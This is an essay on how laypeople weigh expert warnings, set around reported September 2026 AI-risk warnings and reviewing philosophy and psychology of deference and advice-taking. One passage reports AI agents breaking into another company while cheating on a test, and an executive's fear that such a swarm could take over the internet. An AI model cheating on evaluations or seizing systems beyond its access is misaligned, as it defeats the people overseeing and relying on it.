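# Trust in experts, suspicion of their motives, and belief in warnings about dangerous technology

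## What people judge when an expert warns of a danger

A new technology may be dangerous in ways that only a few specialists can assess. Everyone else has to decide whether to believe them, and so ends up judging how much they know, what they stand to gain, and whose side they are on. Deference means believing a claim because someone thought to know more believes it, without checking the reasons oneself. People must decide whether to defer both when an expert warns that a technology is dangerous and when an expert says it is safe enough. Artificial intelligence is now the most prominent case, because many of the people warning of existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, also build it.

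### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on the social network X that he was resigning from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He had worked there for four months, after more than two years at its rival OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.) Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explained that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who can see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

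The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed with Coxon while staying in his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence.

Coxon's resignation post spread widely. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), reported that it reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported over 115 million views on the Wednesday, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported 142 million soon afterwards. It is safer to treat these figures as views than as people, since one person can view a post several times. Within two days, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, and Senator Ted Cruz, who mostly wants to build it before China does, were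 both calling the risks dangerous.

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, while trying to cheat on a test. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, behaving as badly, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with an employee's access, common safety standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, and, as far as possible, coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic promised to accept the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Companies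 would keep training new models throughout.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the rivals voiced their agreement within nine hours. The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but details still had to be worked out.

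The same day, David Sacks, a former Trump official, questioned the companies' motives and dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance by shutting out smaller rivals. From the left, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made a similar argument to business readers in October.

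Some of the most powerful executives in technology opposed slowing AI development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). On 15 September the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, advised, "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Executives who oppose a slowdown ask the public for a similar kind of trust to those who claim that AI is safe, although the two positions are not quite the same.

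### A claim that listeners cannot check

The public cannot test Hubinger's 10 percent, because it is a personal estimate of something that has never happened and some of the evidence behind such estimates is not public. The large AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before anyone else sees them, as Axios noted, and have early data on future models months ahead, so their staff often warn about progress that outsiders cannot inspect. An executive who gives assurances that a company can keep its own systems safe also draws on private knowledge.

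The difficulty is old, and AI is only an extreme case of it. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) observe in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* that nobody can fully understand all of science, so people rely on trust as a crucial shortcut for evaluating scientific claims. In their account, trusting someone means being willing to believe and act on what that person says, which involves some vulnerability because the listener bears the consequences if the person is wrong.

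The shortcut works better on some parts of a warning than on others. Coxon's post claimed both that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that the danger is real. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, thinks the press too rarely makes such distinctions. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepted that someone who had spent about three years at the two companies could presumably testify to what many people there think, but he judged other parts of the warning speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. Hubinger's reply supports the claim about belief roughly as directly as a colleague's word can, but it supports the claim about danger only to the extent that AI researchers' beliefs reflect the facts.

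### Expertise and trustworthiness

Psychologists use the term "source credibility" for how believable a speaker is, and they divide it into perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan defines the term this way and illustrates it with Hovland and Weiss's 1951 study, *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*. Participants read articles arguing for positions on various issues, some from sources they would trust and some from sources they would not. The topics included antihistamine drugs and atomic submarines. No atomic submarine had yet put to sea, so an ordinary reader had little to go on besides the source.

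Participants discounted the material from the untrustworthy sources when they read it, but four weeks later much of that scepticism had gone. Hovland and Weiss thought people had come to separate the content from its source, and so accepted material they had earlier doubted. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. If it carries over to AI, a person who dismissed Hubinger's estimate as marketing in September might by October remember the 10 percent but forget why they dismissed it. A reassurance from an interested party could become more convincing in the same way.

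The experiment is less useful for learning what makes a source credible. People usually think a source they trust is also better informed, so comparing good and bad sources does not show whether trust or perceived knowledge changed their opinions.

In a 1995 model by Mayer and colleagues, which van Antwerpen and colleagues adopt, trust depends on how the listener sees the speaker's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is the same as expertise, while integrity and benevolence are two parts of trustworthiness. Integrity means that the speaker keeps to principles the listener accepts, including honesty, and benevolence means that the speaker wishes the listener well. A speaker can have benevolence without integrity, like a campaigner who exaggerates a danger to keep people safe, or integrity without benevolence, like a scientist who reports the danger accurately but does not care who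 gets hurt.

In their own experiments, van Antwerpen and colleagues varied the speaker's ability, through field of expertise, and integrity, through conflicts of interest. They did not vary benevolence, because it is more subjective, hard to convey in a short news article and often less apparent in reporting. That is a sensible choice for a laboratory, but people plainly argue about experts' benevolence.

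Critics attacked all three qualities in September. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, questioned the warners' ability, describing them as people "without the experience, wisdom, or credentials" to make such a claim. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, also found it odd that a junior researcher had set off the panic, but conceded that nobody could call Geoffrey Hinton a foot soldier. Hinton won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about its dangers, and told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". So even if the complaint about credentials is fair to Coxon, it is not enough to dismiss the warning. Sacks, Seymour and Serazio questioned the warners' integrity. A thread attacked Coxon's benevolence, portraying Coxon as a Democratic operative, someone working for the other side.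 Marcus, who rejects the extinction scenario, found no real evidence for the story.

### Money, reputation and ideology

The argument about integrity is mostly about perceived incentives, meaning what a listener thinks the speaker gains or loses by making a claim. Van Antwerpen and colleagues separate monetary interests from personal ones, such as a scientist's stake in a rival theory. In the AI dispute, the personal interests are of two kinds, reputation and ideology.

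The financial incentive is the easiest to see. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that when Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for possible stock-market listings that could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars. (Altman said that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.) *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) lists several ways critics think AI companies profit from warnings. One is that customers will assume a product capable of killing everyone is also capable of office work. Another is that talk of extinction crowds out coverage of harms that AI is already doing. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which lawmakers decide that the product is too dangerous for most firms and leave it to a few large ones. Alexander thinks all of these explanations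 are false. They also depend on different reactions, since hype has to impress customers and investors, while regulatory capture requires frightening legislators into restrictions that also bind the company. Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt"; he told Mills that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held some in OpenAI. There are also financial incentives on the other side of the debate, since Nvidia sells more chips if nobody slows down.

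A claim can affect the reputation of the person or company making it, even when it doesn't affect sales. Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible AI company since its founders left OpenAI in 2021, and a warning from its chief executive helps maintain that reputation. Its opponents also have reputations at stake. Marcus has called the extinction scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in print, and would lose some standing if they came to seem likely.

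An ideological incentive is the wish to see a cause advance. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, introduced Amodei as "the effective altruist". Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. A reader who sees the label can attribute the warning to the group's beliefs rather than to a financial motive.

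None of these incentives shows that a speaker is wrong, or even biased. A conflict of interest is a stake that could bias what an expert believes or says, whether or not it does. Testing whether experts mean what they say is different from testing whether their beliefs are biased. Sacks suspected that the executives did not mean what they said, and evidence of sincerity, such as a resignation that required personal sacrifice, would count against that suspicion. It would not count against Ball's charge that the technology companies spent years cultivating a myth of their own genius and now seem to believe it.

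### Too much weight, or too little

Credibility bias is giving a speaker's standing more or less weight than it deserves as evidence for a claim. The right weight can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the statement is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose a listener initially sees a 5 percent chance that some technology is dangerous, and experts of a certain kind are twice as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it is not. Their warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 9.5 percent. A listener who is in awe of their credentials and treats the ratio as ten ends up at about 34 percent, which is excess belief. Another assumes they would give the warning either way, treats the ratio as one, and stays at 5 percent, which is excess doubt.

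Doubt often seems to go further than that. A warning with a ratio of one is evidence of neither danger nor safety, so someone who takes a warning for a sales pitch and concludes that there is nothing to fear has dropped below 5 percent without a reason. A reassurance that a company would have given either way should also leave the estimate unchanged.

Both complaints appear in the September dispute. Ball thinks the press was too ready to believe, since it mostly assumed that the people making the technology "surely" know best. Alexander in effect accuses the cynics of doubting too much. Which of them is right depends on the ratio that these warnings deserve, which nobody can determine from the warnings themselves.

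There are five views on how much weight to give an expert's warning. The first is that laypeople should defer to experts, because an expert's belief is usually better evidence than anything laypeople could work out alone. The second is that listeners should discount warnings from people who profit by them, because those people have a reason to warn whether or not the danger is real. The third is that AI companies' warnings deserve belief because giving them goes against the companies' own interests. The fourth, which describes what people do more than what they ought to do, is that people trust experts who share their values. The fifth is that listeners should judge the argument and ignore who is making it.

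## The view that laypeople should defer to those who know more

Most of what anyone believes about technology comes from other people. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) listed some things he believed without having evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because life is too short and much of the evidence takes years of training to understand. The philosophical case for deference starts from these limits on time and training.

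### Good reasons at second hand

Suppose an expert has evidence for a claim and a layperson has none. The layperson may still have good reasons to think that the expert has done the work needed to get the evidence. Hardwig argued that this gives the layperson a good reason to believe the claim, although an odd one, because it isn't evidence for the claim itself. Learning that a toxicologist has studied a chemical, for example, does not strengthen the case against it. The layperson may rely on someone who relies on someone else in turn, but the person at the end of that chain has to have the evidence.

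Hardwig thought this kind of reason was good enough even for a layperson who could never do the research, judge it or understand it. Otherwise, he argued, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. He also drew the stronger conclusion that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on an illness and then makes their own diagnosis replaces a well-tested opinion with a crude one. In his view, laypeople can raise objections but have to let experts decide whether they are any good.

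Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Physicists and technicians spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. In such a paper, many authors would not know how a given number was obtained.

The argument applies only to questions that sustained inquiry can help to answer, because those are the questions on which Hardwig expected experts to be less mistaken than laypeople. Inquiry can clearly help to answer whether an AI agent can break into a company's network, but it may not help, or not yet, with whether AI will kill everyone within a decade. It is therefore hard to say how much better Hubinger's 10 percent is than a thoughtful outsider's guess.

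Hardwig also allowed laypeople to refuse to defer when they have grounds to think an expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure from the field. He noticed that these charges do more damage when laypeople make them than when other experts do. Experts can test a biased colleague's argument, while a layperson can only accept or reject it. This may partly explain why the September 2026 dispute focused so much on motives, since people who cannot inspect an unreleased model have little else to examine.

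When experts disagree, Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend belief or, if they can't, to admit that their choice has no rational basis. This advice isn't much help with AI, where Hinton and Marcus disagree about whether extinction is even a serious possibility.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that laypeople usually lack an expert's reasons but can have their own reasons for thinking that one expert has better grounds than another. He discussed five possible sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

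Laypeople can seldom tell whether an expert's technical premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion, so they have trouble judging the argument directly. Goldman suggested that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the listener can't judge the answers. He warned against relying on quick, polished delivery, which a coached witness can fake. A listener could apply this test to a long debate between Hubinger and Marcus. It is much harder to apply to Coxon's resignation post or the Nvidia chief's call for speed, because nobody has to answer objections in either.

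Agreement among experts seems more promising, but Goldman showed that a head count can mislead. Suppose two experts both warn of a danger. The likelihood ratio for the pair of warnings is

When two experts warn that a technology is dangerous, the strength of their combined evidence depends on how many times more likely both warnings would be if the technology were dangerous than if it were not. This ratio is the product of two others. The first is how many times more likely the first expert would be to warn if there were a danger than if there were none. The second is the same ratio for the second expert, given that the first has warned.

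If the second expert would repeat the first expert's warning whether or not it was true, the last bracket equals one and the second warning adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, but the same holds for someone who agrees with the guru only 40 percent of the time, if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong.

The listener who starts at 5 percent rises to about 9.5 percent on hearing a warning with a likelihood ratio of two. A second warning from an equally reliable expert, whose judgment is independent of the first's given the facts, would raise the estimate to about 17 percent. If the second expert only repeated the first, the estimate would stay at 9.5 percent. If the second expert would back the first 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and 60 percent of the time when it isn't, that backing would raise the estimate to about 12 percent.

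Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is therefore further evidence of danger only to the extent that Hubinger would have been less likely to agree if the danger were not real. They worked at the same company and had probably heard many of the same arguments, so the agreement is weaker evidence, though it still counts. Executives' assurances are likewise weaker evidence when they repeat one another. Goldman thought that a smaller group of more reliable and more independent experts could outweigh a larger one, and he would not have believed creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists had outnumbered the biologists.

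He treated credentials as another form of agreement, since a degree or a prize shows that established people in a field judged someone competent by its standards. Hinton's Nobel prize is strong evidence that he understands neural networks, the kind of system behind modern AI. It is weaker evidence that he can forecast extinction, a skill for which no field has an established test. Marcus's credentials in cognitive science are limited in the same way when he dismisses the possibility of extinction.

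Laypeople can often find information about experts' interests more easily. Goldman cited a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not show which conclusions were wrong, and the companies may have chosen to fund studies of better drugs. If only one of two experts has a distorting interest, and the listener has nothing else to go on, Goldman would trust the other. That rule doesn't help much in choosing between Amodei and the head of Nvidia, because both have money at stake. Goldman was more worried about biases shared by a whole field, because then the experts who corroborate a claim have the same bias. AI safety researchers may gain funding when donors take the danger seriously, and engineers who build the products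 have reasons to think them safe enough.

Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of expertise. Almost nobody alive in 2001 could check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in April 2130, but anyone there on the day could see whether it was right. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

A forecast of extinction like Hubinger's is unusually poorly suited to this test. If it comes true, no one will be alive to confirm it, and if everyone is alive in ten years, that will hardly count against an estimate of 10 percent, which implies a 90 percent chance of survival. Nearer predictions are more useful. Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet covered only the next 6 to 12 months, so by late 2027 people will at least know much more about what such agents can do. Outsiders can also check predictions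 that AI progress will stall. A good record of predicting capabilities would still be only indirect evidence about catastrophe, since someone could be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether people keep control of it.

Some philosophers doubt that these methods work well enough. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices will do badly if they try to settle an issue themselves, but argues that judging the testifiers won't reliably lead them to a better-justified view either. Mizrahi goes further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, arguing that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Mizrahi had earlier argued that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements. That cannot be true of every field, since physicists predict eclipses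 better than novices do. The objection is more serious for forecasts of unprecedented events, because experts get no feedback on their mistakes.

### Anderson's checks for citizens

Anderson (2011) was more optimistic in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. She described how someone with a high-school education and a web browser could check a scientist's expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", by which she meant a willingness to answer to other inquirers.

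She ranked people by expertise. Laypeople are at the bottom, and scientists with doctorates in other subjects are not much higher. Above them come scientists trained in the field, then those who publish in it, those whose results other experts use, and finally the field's leaders. Conflicts of interest, faked data, selective statistics and misrepresentation of opponents all count against honesty. Signs of irresponsibility include withholding data without good reason, taking a claim to the press or politicians before making the case to other experts, and repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation.

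Anderson illustrated the last sign with a person who says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist lists a series leading from four-legged land animals to modern whales, and the person repeats that there are no such fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that this is not a reply. If the person had objected that two of the animals were reptiles, that would have been a reply, though a false one, and the listener would have needed more knowledge to reject it.

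Anderson applied the checks to the question of climate change. A reader who started from the Wikipedia article on global warming could quickly find a survey of published papers. Of those papers, 75 percent endorsed or took for granted human-caused warming, 25 percent took no position because they dealt with methods or the ancient climate, and none rejected it. The reader could also find surveys of climate scientists and a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the international body that assesses the research. Anderson concluded that citizens could easily recognise the consensus, and blamed the gap between scientists and the American public partly on irresponsible media and on people mixing mainly with their own political side.

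The same checks give a much less clear result for AI. Hinton is near the top of the ladder for machine learning, but it is unclear which field's ladder applies to claims about extinction. AI companies withhold some relevant data, though they may have good reasons, including security. Coxon and Amodei made their September warnings directly to the public, as did the executives who argued against slowing down. By Anderson's standard, this counts against both sides, although that seems harsh on an employee who believes there is no time to publish in journals.

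Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until experts reach a consensus. But a person who believes neither the warning nor the reassurance can still think a 5 percent chance of disaster is worth acting on.

### Whether an expert's word replaces one's own reasons

Deference can be more or less complete. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* that when people recognise someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief should replace their own reasons for belief. They still have those reasons but set them aside, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't also consider being in a hurry. Philosophers call this preemption. The alternative is to weigh the expert's opinion together with everything else one knows.

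The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose a layperson is right about some kind of question 60 percent of the time, an expert is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the layperson always follows the expert, they will be right 80 percent of the time. If they overrule the expert in a random quarter of their disagreements, that drops to 75 percent. Zagzebski added an experiment with a light that flashes green three-quarters of the time. Rats learn to bet on green every time, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People tend to guess green on only three-quarters of the trials, which would make them right about 62 percent of the time.

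Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, defends preemption but rejects this argument for it. Raz's example was a decision whether to sell shares, where not deciding has the same result as not selling. With beliefs, one can also suspend judgement. In the example above, a layperson who always deferred to the expert would hold true beliefs on 80 percent of questions and false ones on 20 percent. One who believed the expert only when the two agreed would hold true beliefs on 48 percent and false ones on 8 percent. Someone who cares more about avoiding error than about having an opinion might well prefer that.

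A legislator voting on whether to slow AI training is closer to Raz's shareholder, because abstaining leaves the training to continue. But Keren points out that Raz's argument also depends on both kinds of mistake being about equally bad. If AI could kill everyone, a fatal failure to delay would be worse than a needless delay, and the expert who is right more often is not necessarily the one to follow. For example, someone could be right nine times out of ten by always saying that a technology is safe.

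Keren also objects that an authority must have good reasons for a belief, and that being less likely to be wrong than the listener isn't enough. If someone is very likely to be wrong about a question and a second-year student is slightly less likely to be wrong, that person does not become justified in believing whatever the student says. Similarly, AI researchers could forecast the effects of superintelligence better than the public does and still forecast them badly.

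Keren's own case for preemption rests on what trust involves. Parents who install hidden cameras to watch a babysitter do not trust the babysitter, and someone who insists on checking all the evidence likewise does not trust the speaker for the truth. This seems right about trust, but it leaves open how often such trust is wise.

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that when people form beliefs, they should never let an authority's word replace all their other reasons. If they did, a member of a cult could rationally believe anything the leader teaches. Zagzebski had replied to a similar worry with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, saying that the patient would stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that the prescription seems absurd only because of what the patient already knows about pills, so the patient is still weighing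 the doctor's word against other reasons. Raz's argument is that people are more accurate when they defer completely than when they weigh the expert's opinion against their own reasons. But a person could give the expert's opinion so much weight that it nearly always won, and would lose little or nothing in accuracy by still considering other reasons. Following the expert except when one knows the expert is wrong would be more accurate still.

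Lackey proposes treating experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear experts from both sides and reach their own verdict. Advisers also need to be able to explain their views. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist who hasn't seen the test results tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague. The diagnosis is true and the oncologist knows it, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it, since she couldn't answer the patient's questions. A researcher who repeats a colleague's 10 percent estimate without being able to explain it would be in a similar position.

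Explanations help people choose an expert as well as understand one. Lackey says that a layperson who can't tell which expert is more reliable can often tell which is clearer, more open-minded or a better listener. But those qualities also make a good salesman, and Goldman had already warned about polished speakers. Still, weighing an expert's opinion alongside other reasons suits the AI dispute better than letting it replace them. When two recognised experts contradict each other, a listener cannot let both opinions replace everything else, and needs the reasons that preemption sets aside to choose between them. Lackey's earlier *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) was more cautious and concluded that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

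### How far people move towards advice

In surveys, most people express confidence in scientists. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* (Lupia, Allison and colleagues, 2024) reports a February 2023 survey of 1,638 American adults. In it, 84 percent were at least somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information about their own area, but only 38 percent were very confident, and 70 percent thought scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. General confidence in scientists does not show how far someone will change their mind when a scientist disagrees with them.

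Psychologists measure that more directly. In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

The weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Suppose a person thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a technology will cause a catastrophe, hears an expert put it at 25 percent, and settles on 11 percent. The person has moved 6 points out of a possible 20, so the weight of advice is 0.3.

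Many experimenters have found that people give their own opinion more weight than someone else's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this pattern "egocentric discounting". They also found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than to gain. If this carries over to public warnings, one conspicuous false alarm could lose an expert more trust than several correct warnings had gained.

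People may discount advice because they know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. Even so, discounting it is usually a mistake. When two people are about equally well informed and make independent errors, the average of their estimates tends to be more accurate than either, which implies giving the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants improved after taking advice but missed an average of 13 percent of the accuracy they could have gained. They favoured their own judgement even in an experiment where the researchers told them how accurate they and the adviser were.

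*Advice taking and decision-making*, a 2006 review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal, covered the early experiments and sorted the influences on advice-taking, including the person's confidence, what they know about the adviser and the rewards for accuracy. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 participants. The average weight was 0.39. It was 0.48 for advisers whose description suggested high-quality advice, such as experts, 0.37 for those described neutrally and 0.32 for those whose description suggested low quality. The difference between neutral and low was not statistically significant, so signs of high quality seem to raise an adviser's influence more than signs of low quality reduce it. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished lowered the figure for high-quality advisers to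 0.41.

Zagzebski's view implies a weight of 1 for a recognised authority. Even when people think the advice is good, they move only about halfway toward it, so they are weighers in Lackey's sense who hold rather firmly to their own opinions. In the example above, a weight of 0.48 would move the listener from 5 percent to nearly 15 percent.

The average weight people give to advice can hide large differences between them. If three people in ten adopted an expert's figure outright and seven ignored it, the mean would be 0.3, although nobody had moved 30 percent of the way. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* also raises this problem. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes experiments by Yaniv in which people gave the most weight to advice near their own estimate of a historical date and the least to advice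 far from it. A person who thinks extinction from AI is absurd may therefore give less weight to Hubinger's figure than a person who already half expects it.

AI warnings also differ from the laboratory tasks in ways that could make people defer either more or less. When Bailey and colleagues looked at neutrally described advisers, people moved 35 percent of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55 percent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasting a share price. The chance of a catastrophe is as uncertain as anything in those studies, so people might defer more. But in 111 of the 129 samples the advice came through a computer, mostly from anonymous advisers with no known motive to mislead, so people who suspect the motives behind an AI warning might defer less. Researchers also usually record a move away from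 the advice as zero. Someone who took a warning for a sales pitch and lowered their estimate from 5 percent to 2 would be counted as having ignored it, so the published averages probably overstate deference somewhat.

### Trust where knowledge is low

Across three studies, *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people gave more weight to advice when they trusted the adviser more and when they were less confident in their own estimates. In the first study, the average weight was only 0.24. Trust should therefore matter most on subjects that people know little about.

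Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that pattern in *Perception of Hazards* (2000). They asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various hazards, how much they knew about each, and how much they trusted those responsible for managing it. For hazards that people knew little about, those with more trust saw smaller risks and larger benefits. For hazards that people felt they knew well, trust did not correlate significantly with either. Siegrist and Cvetkovich inferred that people use trust as a substitute for knowledge. The results are correlations, so part of the explanation may be that people who already think a technology is harmless are more willing to trust whoever runs it.

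Few people know much about how advanced AI works, so their opinions of it probably depend heavily on trust. But Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) measured trust in the people who manage a hazard, and that kind of trust reassures people. With AI, the managers are also giving some of the warnings. A person who comes to trust Anthropic more might believe Amodei's warning and become more worried, or might conclude that the technology is in good hands and become less worried. The study does not show which effect would be larger.

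### Whether learning of a consensus changes belief

Anderson considered the agreement of a whole field, rather than the advice of one expert, the best guide a layperson has. Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed a "gateway belief model," in which people's beliefs about scientific agreement shape their other beliefs. In this model, a person who learns that nearly all the experts agree becomes more convinced that the problem is real and more worried about it, and therefore more willing to support action.

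*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015) tested the gateway belief model with 1,104 Americans. Some participants read that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. On average, they raised their estimate of the share of scientists who agree by about 13 percentage points. Their own beliefs about climate change, their worry and their support for action changed much less, but these tended to change more in people whose estimate rose more.

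The legal scholar Dan Kahan reanalysed the data in 2017 and objected that participants who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in belief in climate change or support for action. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that their model predicts an indirect effect, through the perceived consensus, which can exist even when the overall difference is too small to detect. That is true, but the evidence for an indirect effect is weaker, because the experimenters could randomly assign who saw the message but not whose estimate of the consensus would rise. People who changed their minds about the consensus may simply be more open to changing their minds about other things.

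A much larger online experiment, which Bojana Večkalov and colleagues reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), has since settled part of this. Among its 10,527 participants, the message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect, but raised people's own beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10. The estimated increase in worry was 0.05, too small to distinguish confidently from zero, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no further difference.

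Learning what experts think therefore mostly changes people's beliefs about expert opinion, and has less effect on their beliefs about the issue itself. The same may be true of Coxon's post, which could persuade readers that many AI researchers fear extinction while hardly changing how likely those readers think extinction is. The climate effects may be small partly because many participants had heard the message before. The message worked better on people who were less familiar with it, and also on people with less trust in climate scientists and people on the political right. The last two results are a problem for critics who expect cultural loyalties to block such messages.

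People might have more to learn about a newer subject such as AI. But a message like "97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming" requires a consensus, and surveys of AI researchers show wide disagreement about the chance of extinction.

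## The view that warnings from people who profit should be discounted

Without a consensus to defer to, the public has to judge individual speakers. Hardwig accepted that laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome. Critics of the AI companies turn that exception into a general rule, under which a warning counts for less if the person giving it profits from it. The rule seems right but incomplete. The critics seldom say how much less the warning should count, and not all of them apply the rule to people who profit from reassurance.

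### Knowledge bias and reporting bias

In a 1978 article, *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken called biased belief "knowledge bias" and biased speech "reporting bias". A speaker has a knowledge bias if their background has shown them a skewed sample of the facts, and a reporting bias if they slant what they say to please an audience or serve an interest.

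Eagly and colleagues had students read a speech attacking a company for polluting a river. The speech was more persuasive when students thought the speaker had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters than when they thought an environmentalist was addressing other environmentalists. This was because students could attribute the environmentalist's speech to the speaker's background or audience rather than to the state of the river.

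Both biases can occur inside an AI company. A researcher whose job is to provoke bad behaviour from AI models sees a great deal of it and may overestimate the danger, while an engineer who mostly hears from satisfied customers may underestimate it. Both may be saying what they honestly believe, so checking whether they are lying would not reveal the bias.

Some of the attacks on Coxon concerned knowledge bias. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, granted that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that his technical ability was real, but called him a "long-time AGI doomer" who had held his views before he joined either company. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) If so, Coxon might have warned of disaster whatever he saw at work, and the public can learn less from his resignation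 about what goes on inside the companies. He may still have seen something alarming, since people who fear AI have more reason than most to look for danger.

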